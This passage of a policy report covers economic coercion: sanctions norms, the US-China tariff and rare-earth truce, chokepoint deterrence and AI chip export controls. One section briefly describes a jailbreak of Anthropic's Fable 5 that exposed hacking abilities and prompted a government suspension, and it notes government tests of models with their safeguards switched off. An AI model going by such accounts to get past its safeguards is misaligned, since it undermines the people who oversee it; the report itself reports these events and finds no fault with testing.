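| Neutral infrastructure | No use of critical financial systems, civil aviation, internet cables or shipping routes as economic weapons | Whether someone has lost access, and on whose orders |
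| Impact assessments | A study of likely harm before major sanctions begin, repeated at intervals | Whether a study exists, and who carried it out |
| Multilateral oversight | A body of independent experts to monitor compliance and hear complaints | Whether governments answer its questions |

Governments already accept much of the first principle. The second would go well beyond current practice, because neither the Rome Declaration nor Resolution 2664 protects a country's ordinary fuel imports. A fuel shortage in 2026 has hurt Cuba's hospitals, which need fuel as much as medicine.

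The third principle might have prohibited the 2022 freeze on Russia's reserves. Bruno Le Maire, then France's finance minister, said publicly that week that the sanctions would make the Russian economy collapse. The rouble soon recovered, so a tribunal would have to decide whether the principle covers a collapse that officials expected but that did not last.

The fourth principle is the most ambitious because it would protect hubs themselves. Whoever controls a critical payment system or cable would have to keep it politically neutral. Under this rule, the EU could not have ordered SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks in 2012, and the United States could not have threatened SWIFT into doing so again in 2018. The rule would remove much of the power that Farrell and Newman describe, or at least the power to exclude. It would also protect the banks of a country that invades another.

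The treaty would matter little without the United States, which imposes the most sanctions and controls access to the dollar. The EU's agreement would also matter, because SWIFT and Euroclear are both in Belgium. China would have to accept that the rules also cover pressure it does not admit to. Supporters could start without these powers, as the campaign against landmines did, but the treaty would then mostly bind countries that rarely impose sanctions.

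Millar and Tilahun think a new treaty is unlikely in the near term. They suggest that like-minded states begin with a voluntary code of conduct and turn it into a treaty later, and they think refusing to join would damage a state's reputation. They also point out that governments accepted rules to protect medical care and relief in war. An army that spares enemy hospitals can hope that the enemy will spare its own. But a large economy that sanctions a small one has little to fear in return, so limits on economic coercion would have to depend mostly on reputation.

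Checking compliance would also be difficult. Millar and Tilahun compare their oversight body to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose inspectors can test a sample for a banned substance. No comparable test can show that sanctions caused a death. Iraq's government falsified the data that the world used to judge the embargo against it, and another sanctioned government could do the same.

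An oversight body could avoid some of this trouble by measuring the more immediate effects of sanctions. Majdzadeh recommends tracking medicine shortages, delayed orders, interrupted treatment and cases of overcompliance, and he has developed a monitoring tool for the World Health Organization's regional office. The UN's special rapporteur on unilateral coercive measures is preparing an online system to track humanitarian effects, according to the University of Essex's *The human cost of economic sanctions* (2025). Suppliers and banks outside the target country would also have records of refused orders and payments, which its government would find harder to invent.

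### Limits that protect people rather than forbid tools

The limits governments have accepted so far mostly protect certain goods or people, whatever tool a state uses. The Rome Declaration protects food from every kind of pressure. Resolution 2664 lets aid through but leaves each asset freeze in place. The American ambassador who introduced it told the Council that the obstacles to aid had nothing to do with the merits of sanctions. The retreat from complete embargoes did restrict a tool, but its purpose was to protect civilians. Governments later combined narrower sanctions on Syria into something close to an embargo, while keeping exemptions for humanitarian aid.

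Exemptions for food and medicine are easier to agree on because they avoid the question of which pressure is legitimate. Governments that disagree about whether Iran or Israel deserves sanctions can still agree that a shipment of insulin should get through. It is also easier to tell whether a shipment contains food than whether a tariff is coercive. And a government that exempts food gives up little leverage, because it can still block money, machinery and exports.

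This also explains why the protection is so narrow. It does nothing, for example, for a country that has lost access to advanced AI chips. It may even prolong some sanctions, and China's representative warned in 2022 that the new exemption should not make them permanent. Of Millar and Tilahun's six principles, the neutrality of critical infrastructure departs furthest from this pattern, because it would require powerful states to give up a means of pressure even when no civilian was going hungry. Those states have not yet accepted any general limit of that kind.

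## What restrains states if no taboo does?

Even when closing a chokepoint would be legal and shock nobody, a state may leave it open because the target could retaliate, because closing it could cost the state's own companies too much, or because customers everywhere might look for another supplier. For more than two decades, the United States rarely had to worry about retaliation in kind. It now faces rivals with chokepoints of their own, as *The Weaponized World Economy* argued in Foreign Affairs. Its contest with China since early 2025 is the best available test of what restrains a powerful state.

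### Tariffs and rare earths

These were the main moves. Most of the tariff rates come from Reuters' *How Trump and Xi went from tariff war to trade truce* (2026).

| When | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| February–March 2025 | Puts a 20% tariff on Chinese goods over fentanyl and migration | Taxes American energy, cars and farm goods; restricts exports of five metals |
| April 2025 | Raises its new tariffs to 145% | Raises its tariffs to 125%; requires export licences for seven rare earths |
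| May 2025 | Cuts the tariffs to 30% | Cuts its tariffs to 10% |
| September–October 2025 | Extends export controls to affiliates of listed firms; announces a further 100% tariff | Extends its rare earth controls to more metals and to goods made abroad |
| 30 October 2025 | Trims tariffs; suspends the affiliates rule for a year | Suspends the October controls for a year; resumes soybean purchases |
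| September–November 2026 | Agrees to extend the truce to 10 January 2027 | Keeps the October controls and a 24% tariff suspended until then |

China's export licences probably did more to change American policy than its tariffs did. China had 91% of the world's capacity for refining rare earths in 2024, according to figures in EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026). China's exports of rare earth magnets in May 2025 were about three quarters lower than a year earlier, and Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week because it had run short of magnets. The two governments had cut their tariffs that month, but Chinese officials were still slow to grant licences. Washington responded by stopping sales of chip-design software and jet engine parts to China. In June, at talks in London, each side agreed to release the exports it was holding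 back.

The autumn round followed the same course with larger threats. On 29 September the US Commerce Department ruled that any company at least half owned by firms on its export blacklist would face the same restrictions as its owners. Officials wanted to stop blacklisted firms from buying through subsidiaries, but the rule also hit thousands of companies that Washington had never named. On 9 October China announced that foreign manufacturers would need its permission to export goods in which Chinese rare earths made up 0.1% or more of the value. Trump answered with the 100% tariff, to start on 1 November. He met Xi Jinping in South Korea on 30 October, and they agreed a truce before the tariff or most of the new Chinese controls had taken effect. China kept the licences it had introduced in April.

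The truce outlasted several shocks in 2026. In February the US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs Trump had imposed under emergency powers, and he replaced them with a temporary 10% duty on all countries. In July the United States put a 12.5% tariff on goods from 60 trading partners, including China, over forced labour. When Xi visited Washington in September, the two governments extended the truce by two months and agreed to discuss tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods (The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks*, 2026). China confirmed its side of the extension on 9 November, a day before the truce was due to expire (AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months*, 2026), but kept a separate 10% tariff on American goods.

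Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, for the third time that year. They were warm in public but reached no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or technology. Three days earlier Washington had tightened its rules on advanced chips, and China's April licences were still in force. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that a joint Board of Trade had met for the first time the week before, by video. The two leaders expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami. By early December the truce had five weeks left. If it lapses, the Chinese controls return automatically, which AlterNet's *Trump races to stop November 10 time bomb* (2026) described as a threat to the production of smartphones and F-35 fighter jets.

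### Retaliation and cost

A state often faces retaliation and the cost of its own measures at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. Washington might well have cut its 145% tariffs on Chinese goods in May 2025 even if China had not retaliated. A tariff that high nearly stops trade, and Americans had bought about $439 billion of Chinese goods in 2024. American importers cancelled orders, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the tariffs the equivalent of an embargo.

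The affiliates rule is better evidence that the threat of retaliation restrains states. Washington had long treated export controls as security measures that were not open to trade bargaining, yet it suspended the rule after a month, when American companies had hardly begun to feel its cost. China's threat to the supply of rare earths is the most plausible reason.

China had much less to lose from using its own weapon, rare earth magnets. It sells roughly $3 billion of them a year, less than a thousandth of its exports, so it could stop most of those sales for months without noticing the loss. The prospect of economic loss therefore restrains a government that threatens its whole market far more than one that controls a small and irreplaceable input. Preparation also helped China. Ratner (2026) writes in *The Fault Lines in China's Power* that Beijing had spent years working out where it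 could squeeze Washington hardest, while the United States was not ready to do the same to China. Ratner was a senior Pentagon official under President Biden, so he is partly judging his own government.

But China's retaliation did not work at once. On 9 April 2025 Trump paused the highest of his new tariffs for other countries but raised those on China further because it had retaliated. A smaller country would have concluded that it was safer to keep quiet, and most did keep quiet. China's retaliation worked only because China could endure the tariffs until shortages reached American factories.

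The Supreme Court's February 2026 ruling placed a domestic restraint on Washington that Beijing does not face, because China has no court that could limit Xi in the same way. Before the ruling, the president could threaten a new tariff and order it the same day. Most of the remaining tariff laws require an investigation or limit the rate or duration. Trump could still impose tariffs after the ruling, but his sudden threats became less believable.

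### Deterrence or a pause

In deterrence, each side holds back for as long as it expects unacceptable retaliation, whereas in a pause each side holds back only until it is ready. The two look alike from outside, but they differ in whether the governments are content to stay vulnerable.

The United States and China are both reducing their exposure to each other's economic pressure. In July 2025 the Pentagon bought a stake in MP Materials, which runs the only large American rare earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. The company plans to open a much larger magnet factory in 2028. China has been reducing its exposure for longer. The United States supplied about 40% of China's soybean imports in 2016 but about 20% in 2024, after Trump's first trade war had sent Chinese buyers to Brazil. In September 2025 China bought no soybeans from American farmers, and the following month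 it used its return to the market as a bargaining chip.

Jean-François Di Meglio of the Asia Centre, a French research institute, saw in Shenzhen "both a willingness to decouple" and an acceptance that it would take time, according to EconoTimes. That description fits the truce, since the governments first agreed on a year and then on only two months. Analysts told CNA that the new chip rules and the unfinished tariff deal could test the truce (*Warm embrace, fragile truce*, 2026).

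The truce has nevertheless done some of what deterrence should do. China did not bring back its October controls in response to the July tariff or the November chip rule, and Washington has not returned to tariffs above 100%. Each side seems to have learned roughly which measures the other will tolerate. That understanding rests on their current dependence on each other, which both governments are spending money to end.

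Such efforts can shrink a deterrent quickly. Suppose a cut-off costs the target h dollars in the first month, and its loss in each later month is a fraction q of the loss in the month before, because it keeps finding substitutes. If the cut-off never ends, the total loss is

h + hq + hq² + … = h / (1 − q).

In an invented example, a target loses $10 billion in the first month and the loss shrinks by 6% a month, so the total is 10 / 0.06, or about $167 billion. If the target had prepared for three years, so that it lost $5 billion in the first month and the loss shrank by 11% a month, the total would be about $45 billion. Preparation lowers the total by both reducing the initial loss and speeding up the recovery. A state whose rival is preparing may therefore be tempted to use a chokepoint early, while it still works.

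### The economic security dilemma

States see each other's preparations differently from their own. Farrell (2026), in *The chokepoint view has a massive blind spot*, describes an argument he made with Abraham Newman and the political scientist Yeling Tan in Foreign Affairs that October. They argue that ten years ago most governments and businesses saw global supply chains as a source of efficiency, but now see them as a strategic game in which a great power should hold as many chokepoints as it can and deny them to its adversaries. They call this the chokepoint view, and object that it leads officials to count their own and others' capabilities without asking what happens when many countries build them up at once.

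They argue that the result is a security dilemma. The political scientist Robert Jervis explained decades ago how a state that arms only to protect itself can frighten its neighbours into arming too, until all of them are less safe than before. Farrell credits David Bulman and Matt Ferchen, working independently, with the term "economic security dilemma" for the version that involves supply chains and finance.

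The events of autumn 2025 fit this description well, and every government involved said it was protecting its own supplies. American officials thought the affiliates rule closed a loophole, but Beijing saw it as a sudden escalation. Washington then saw the Chinese controls that followed as an attempt to control global manufacturing. Third countries suffered as well. On 30 September the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands, because it feared that the owner would move production abroad. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, and within weeks carmakers in several countries were running out of simple chips that cost a few cents each.

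Jervis thought the security dilemma was mildest when states could tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. That distinction is hard to make with economic measures. Quah (2025), in *Correlating Economic National Security*, lists the usual ones, such as helping infant industries, screening foreign investment and protecting technology with both civilian and military uses, and notes that many observers would consider several of their aims justified. A subsidized mine may protect its owner against a supply cutoff, but it may also become the next chokepoint.

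Even a purely defensive step can alarm a rival, because it weakens the rival's ability to retaliate. If the United States no longer needed Chinese magnets, China would lose its best means of retaliating against American export controls. Nuclear strategists had the same worry about missile defences, because a country that could block retaliation might feel free to strike first. A three-month stockpile is less threatening than full self-sufficiency, and it still protects factories from a sudden cut-off.

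The argument is weaker if one side really is aggressive, because restraint by the other will not calm it. Jervis recognized this problem in the original security dilemma. *The Economic Security Dilemma*, by Christie and Wigell, applies the same concept but also describes Western policy towards Russia before February 2022 as failed economic appeasement. Germany in particular kept buying more Russian gas, hoping that trade would make Moscow cautious. The real disagreement is whether China is mostly afraid or mostly ambitious, and its rare earth controls are consistent with either. They came after American measures, which suggests fear, but Beijing had prepared them years before.

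The dilemma is also a matter of degree. Finding a second supplier for a few critical inputs makes a country safer with little harm to anyone else. The Tony Blair Institute's *Technological Chokepoints* recommends roughly this. It warns that not every chokepoint is existential, and that a country should keep its own leverage as a deterrent and not use it routinely. The advice is sensible but hard to follow, because other governments may doubt the threats of one that has never used a chokepoint.

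### Can a chokepoint deter a war?

The most hopeful claim about chokepoints is that they keep the peace. Pham and Scholten (2026) argue in *The Chain of Peace* that trade still discourages armed conflict, but that the kind of goods traded now matters more than the volume. They write that a country exporting $10 billion of ordinary steel is far more vulnerable than one exporting $1 billion of irreplaceable optics for making chips.

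Pham and Scholten's main example is Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips. They argue that the factories alone would be a reason to invade, contrary to the common view that they protect the island because both China and the United States need them. If TSMC needed only Taiwanese inputs, China could seize its plants and run them, just as an army can seize an oilfield and pump the oil. But the plants depend on lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, chemicals from Japan, and software from the United States and elsewhere. No single country can take over this whole chain, so a conqueror could neither supply nor repair the plants for long.

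This addresses one motive for war, capturing something valuable, but does much less about others. Beijing claimed Taiwan long before the island made chips, and a government that wants territory for national reasons may accept the loss of the factories. It might even welcome that loss if its rivals depended on the factories more than it did.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 is a reason to doubt that trade in general restrains states. Pham and Scholten attribute the failure to the type of goods, since Russia sold mainly oil and gas and could redirect them with manageable disruption. That is reasonable, but Russia also imported Western machinery and chips that were much harder to replace, and it invaded anyway. Either its leaders did not expect a serious cut-off or they did not care enough about one to be deterred.

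Pham and Scholten also discuss the political scientist Dale Copeland, who argues that dependence keeps the peace only while leaders expect to go on trading. A dependent state that expects to lose access may fight sooner, as Japan did in 1941. Existing chokepoints are a problem on this view, because some access has already been cut off. The United States has persuaded the Netherlands to keep ASML's most advanced machines out of China, and Farrell notes that a bill before Congress, the MATCH Act, would stop sales of older ones as well. A threat to withdraw machines cannot deter a country that no longer receives any, so a government that uses a chokepoint to slow a rival down in peacetime has less left to threaten in a crisis.

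Pham and Scholten are probably right that chip supply chains make an invasion of Taiwan more costly and less profitable. But they are rash to call these supply chains the most reliable deterrent available, because nobody can say how Chinese leaders weigh that cost.

### Leaving the dollar

Fear of driving customers away is the mildest of the three restraints, and officials have voiced it for years. In 2016 Jack Lew, then the US Treasury secretary, warned that overusing sanctions could push business out of the American financial system. His successors imposed many more. Close allies have since begun to complain too. At Davos in January 2026 the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, accused great powers of using "tariffs as leverage, financial infrastructure as coercion". *How to Fight an Economic War* (Fishman 2026) opens with that speech.

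Central banks have moved away from the dollar slowly. According to the International Monetary Fund, the dollar's share of their foreign currency reserves fell from 71% in 1999 to just under 59% at the end of 2021, shortly before the freeze on Russia's reserves, and to about 57% in late 2025. That is about half a percentage point a year both before and after the freeze, with no sign that the freeze sped up the decline. Much of the money went into currencies such as the Canadian and Australian dollars, whose governments had joined the sanctions on Russia. The renminbi's share is only about 2%.

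These figures leave out gold. The European Central Bank estimated that, at market prices, gold made up about 20% of all official reserves in 2024, more than the euro, while the dollar made up 46%. Much of gold's gain came from its rising price, but the currency figures alone still understate how many governments fear a freeze.

The dollar also dominates international payments. It accounted for about half the value of those sent over SWIFT in 2025, and the renminbi for about 3%. The dollar is on one side of nearly 90% of currency trades. China's own payment system, CIPS, handled 175 trillion yuan in 2024, over 40% more than the year before, and SWIFT's figures miss some of these payments.

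World averages are a poor measure of how much leverage Washington has lost, however. Moscow says that Russia and China now settle nearly all their trade in roubles and renminbi. This shift hardly affects the dollar's global share, but it matters enormously to Russia. The cost formula for lost suppliers implies that a small alternative can protect a target long before it rivals the dominant one.

The slow pace also makes fear of exit a weak restraint. A president gains from a sanction this year, while the damage to the dollar may appear under a successor, and no single sanction causes much of it. Trump takes the danger seriously, but he responded to it with more coercion. In November 2024 he threatened 100% tariffs on the BRICS countries, a group that includes China, Russia, India and Brazil, if they backed a replacement for the dollar.

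European governments have been more cautious, perhaps because other countries can more easily stop using the euro. The European Central Bank warned repeatedly that confiscating Russia's reserves could make other countries reluctant to hold euros, and in 2025 this was one of the arguments against spending the reserves. Belgium was more concerned about liability, but this is probably the clearest recent case in which fear of losing foreign users helped restrain a government.

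### Why this is not nuclear deterrence

The truce between Washington and Beijing makes it tempting to speak of mutually assured disruption, by analogy with mutually assured destruction. Nuclear weapons are indeed part of the background. The Strategist's *Bookshelf*, an Australian review of a history of economic warfare, lists the Chinese and Russian arsenals among the reasons economic warfare appeals to Washington, because they discourage fighting. Rivals that are afraid to go to war have more reason to compete by other means.

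Economic retaliation, though, can be large or small. China can delay one licence by a week or refuse them all. This makes small threats believable, whereas a threat to answer a minor provocation with a nuclear strike is hard to believe. It also gives the two sides no obvious place to stop. In 2025, the American tariff on Chinese goods rose from 10% to 145% in about ten weeks.

A state can also retaliate economically many times, and both sides learn from each round. China's restrictions on rare earths in 2010 led Japan to find other suppliers, and those of 2025 led the United States to look for mines. Unlike a nuclear threat, an economic threat usually becomes less frightening in the years after it is made, provided the target can afford substitutes. Economic restraint that rests on retaliation therefore has to be renewed constantly, while nuclear restraint has tended to grow stronger with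 each year of non-use.

The greatest difference between a taboo and the threat of retaliation is whom each protects. The United States refrained from using nuclear weapons in Korea and Vietnam, although neither enemy had any. The threat of retaliation gives no such protection to a country that controls no chokepoint. In 2026 the United States kept its truce with China, which could shut down American factories, and in the same months cut off oil to Cuba, which had no comparable way to retaliate.

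## How is an AI lead turned into economic pressure?

China's control of rare earths let it respond to American pressure in 2025. The United States and its allies control most of the chokepoints in artificial intelligence, and Washington has used them against China since 2022. A government with a lead in AI can withhold the machines that make advanced chips, the chips, the use of chips in someone else's data centre, or access to finished models. Researchers call the chips and data centres that train and run AI "compute", and the most capable models of their time "frontier models".

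No country controls the whole AI supply chain. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), written for the research firm Rhodium Group, rates the G7 countries and their partners as dominant in chips and cloud computing, China as dominant in critical raw materials and ahead in energy, and the two sides as level in AI models. The last column of this table is a rough estimate based on how customers use each product.

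| Layer | Who controls it | What a government can withhold | How soon a cut-off hurts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking machines | ASML in the Netherlands, with Japanese and American toolmakers | New machines, spare parts, repairs | Months for repairs, years for new machines |
| Chips | Mainly Nvidia, which designs them, and TSMC, which makes them | New chips | A year or more, since old chips keep working |
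| Rented compute | Data-centre operators in many countries, mostly using Nvidia chips | The use of chips abroad | Days to months, depending on the contract |
| Models | A few companies in the United States and China | Access over the internet | Minutes |

The fastest cut-offs, such as ending access to an AI model, are also the easiest to get around. A customer who loses an American model can switch to another model within days. Several Chinese companies publish "open-weight" models, which anyone with enough chips can download and run without the developer's permission. By contrast, a country that cannot buy ASML's best chipmaking machines may need many years to develop its own, because nobody else sells comparable ones.

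How much the customer loses by switching depends on the task. In July 2026, British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs code in Google's browser. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the program, while the best closed models did in about 20 cases, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have got less out of them. Even so, losing a leading American model might seriously set back a security team, but it would hardly affect an office that used the model to draft letters.

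### From a ban to licensed sales

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the American controls on chips. Its October 2022 rule covered advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. BIS revised that rule in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), then extended the controls to more equipment and more goods made abroad in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The United States claims authority over many foreign products made using American technology, so it can restrict a chip made in Taiwan.

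In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a global framework that sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy chips fairly freely, countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost none, and everyone else faced a cap. The framework also put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control for the first time. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run a copy. Rhodium Group inferred in *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) that one aim was to concentrate the training of frontier models in the United States and trusted partner countries.

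Chip companies and allies in the middle tier protested. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework, though BIS did not formally withdraw most of it until November 2026.

The new administration also began letting more chips through to China. Phenomenal World (2025) reported that security experts and former officials from Trump's first term called one such decision a "strategic misstep", and that some China hawks assumed he wanted concessions in the coming trade talks. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review of licence applications for certain chips, replacing a presumption of refusal. This made Nvidia's H200, one generation behind its Blackwell chips, available to China.

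The conditions in the Federal Register cap the volume of a product going to China at half of what American customers receive. An independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States. The buyer must screen its own customers, and the applicant must list any remote users who are based, or whose parent companies are based, in China, Russia or six other places. Washington can see from that list who is using the chips, which is a modest version of what Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect.

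The government also arranged to take a share of the revenue from the conditional sales. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* describes these sales as a bet that controlling access would preserve leverage. Critics replied that American companies might be financing the Chinese AI industry that would one day replace them.

### The November 2026 rule

These controls left a large gap, because Chinese companies that could not import Nvidia's best chips could lawfully rent them abroad. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) cites Wall Street Journal reporting that huge data centres in Malaysia became an important source of compute for China's leading AI companies. Parekh argues that the US government had chosen this arrangement, and for good reasons. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August 2026 that American officials began mapping the rentals after the release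 of Kimi K3.

BIS announced a rule against such rentals on 15 November, and it took effect four days later. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the announcement (BIS, 2026), which is unusual for a Commerce Department rule. The announcement refers to "super intelligence (SI) chips", but the US government now uses "super intelligence" for all AI, not only AI smarter than people.

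Under the rule's main requirement, anyone who exports advanced AI chips, or passes them on abroad, now needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau, China or another country under an American arms embargo. Compute counts as significant above 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

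That unit is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The H100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2022, performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800 (989 × 16). The threshold is therefore roughly 760 H100s, or a smaller number of newer chips, while the companies that train frontier models use tens of thousands.

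Several provisions make the rule hard to avoid. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot escape the rule by splitting a Chinese customer's work among small sites. The rule also applies when an operator takes on such a customer after the chips have arrived, and it covers foreign machines that contain any American chips, however small their share. Operators that were already selling significant compute to these customers must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions".

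Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, because BIS sees a risk that the chips will end up in China. American companies with data centres there are largely exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. The rule therefore gives American cloud companies an advantage over local competitors, whatever its purpose. It also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to get advanced chips made at foreign factories.

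Private firms reacted before most of the deadlines arrived and, as with sanctions, did more than the rule required. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) relays reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to the four South-East Asian countries. Banks reportedly put loans for related projects on hold, and some operators with Chinese tenants tried to sell their chips.

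Restricted chips also reach China through smuggling. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts, about the output of one large nuclear reactor, have ended up there. They point to trade statistics in which China records 75 times more servers by value from Taiwan than Taiwan reports sending to China. China counts goods by where they were made and Taiwan by where it ships them, so the gap partly reflects goods that passed through other countries. It also includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell. But some shipments through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged around $400,000 a unit, which suggests they were AI servers.

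The rule also leaves a gap in the United States. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company may lawfully build a data centre there and use it from abroad.

### The MATCH Act

Congress wants to go further up the supply chain with the MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware), which would press the Netherlands and Japan to adopt American restrictions on selling chipmaking equipment to China. According to *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026), the two countries would have 150 days to comply before their companies faced penalties and restrictions on access to the American market. The main target is deep ultraviolet lithography, which is older than ASML's best technology but which Chinese factories still buy from the company.

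The bill also covers spare parts and servicing for machines that ASML has already delivered. The machines need regular maintenance, so this provision could reduce Chinese chip production much sooner than a ban on new sales would.

China accounts for about 20% of ASML's sales. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk, while JPMorgan expects the proposed MATCH Act to reduce the company's 2028 revenue by 10%. ASML argues that a blockade would speed up the development of Chinese machines, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026). Because a blockade would reduce its sales, ASML has a reason to argue this whether or not it is true.

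The Dutch government calls the bill an unacceptable attempt to apply American law abroad, and Dutch members of parliament support it. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that allies should agree on export controls through consultation. The White House told European officials that the bill was Congress's own initiative.

As of 5 December 2026, the MATCH Act was not yet law. Its supporters were trying to attach it to the annual defence bill and hoped for a final vote before the end-of-year recess. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so anything attached to it is likely to become law. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that on 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed adding a group of chip measures to the bill.

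The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). A president can offer to relax BIS's rules in a trade negotiation, but could not easily do the same with a ban that Congress had written into law.

### The June directive on Anthropic's models

The most abrupt use of American control over AI affected customers everywhere, including those of allied governments. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June 2026, the American developer Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department about Mythos 5 and Fable 5, its two most advanced models at the time. Anthropic had limited Mythos 5 to selected organizations because of its hacking ability, and had released Fable 5, a more limited version, to the public that week.

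The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign person could use either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening. Its other models stayed available. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, published the same day, describes the order and the company's objections.

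The letter's stated reason was that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might exploit the models, according to a Reuters report relayed in Kim (2026), *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*. But the letter did not explain what those services could do with the models. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also notes that Commerce cited a regulation about military intelligence in particular countries, yet its order covered nearly all foreigners, including citizens of allied countries.

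The immediate trigger seems to have been a "jailbreak", a way of making a model do things its safeguards are meant to block. Researchers at Amazon had found one in Fable 5, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites reports that an American company raised the jailbreak with senior officials. The officials feared that it gave access to the model's full hacking abilities, such as finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them.

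Anthropic disputed how serious this was. It said the jailbreak amounted to asking the model to read some software and fix the flaws, and had exposed only minor flaws that were already known. It argued that if the whole industry had to withdraw products over such findings, nearly all new releases would stop. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

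Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes later tests in which several other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a Chinese open-weight model, reproduced the same demonstration. Anthropic was defending its own product, but if its tests were sound, taking Fable 5 offline denied foreign intelligence services very little.

The government relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. Anthropic said the partners were American organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick also wrote of "significant progress" in talks with the company. Meanwhile, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new filter to block the behaviour in the report.

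Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Lutnick had publicly confirmed the change. Anthropic had agreed to stronger safeguards and closer cooperation with the government, according to MeriTalk.

OpenAI faced a milder version of the same pressure. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at first. OpenAI agreed and described the limit as a short-term step.

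The legality of the June order is doubtful. American law controls exports, and a user who types a question and reads the answer never receives the model itself. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access, and this suggests that many lawmakers thought BIS lacked that power.

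The government could reply that a rival can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking the model huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review finds this reply weak because BIS does not treat ordinary program files the same way, even though an engineer can, with much effort, work out the original code from them. An American customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the order a week later.

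The November rule partly avoids this difficulty because it regulates shipments of chips, which are clearly exports. It also ended the separate export category for model weights, which BIS had created in January 2025 and never enforced.

President Macron of France responded to the June order by warning that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this reaction with the history of satellite navigation. The United States used to deliberately degrade the civilian GPS signal, and after it stopped in 2000 it could still deny the service in a crisis. That possibility helped persuade Europe to build its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. A frontier model is hard to duplicate because two countries control about 90% of the computing power behind such systems.

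### Do the chip controls work?

The controls have probably helped keep China's chips well behind. Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as the best from the Chinese company Huawei, according to David Feith, who says the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. He adds that Huawei's newest chip still trails Nvidia's H100 from 2022. But China was behind before the controls began, so the controls cannot explain the whole gap.

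China has also made progress that the controls were supposed to prevent. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with an advanced chip made in China on older ASML machines. Wilse-Samson's *High Technology Competition* notes that the process was costly and reportedly wasted many chips. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* argues that China can build strong models despite limited compute, which shows how far clever engineering can make up for missing chips.

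The strength of Chinese models is weaker evidence against the controls than it looks, however, because Chinese developers could buy some Nvidia chips under licence, rent others in Malaysia and get more from smugglers. A model trained on restricted chips may show only that enforcement was poor. The November rule should make the effect of the controls easier to judge, if officials enforce it.

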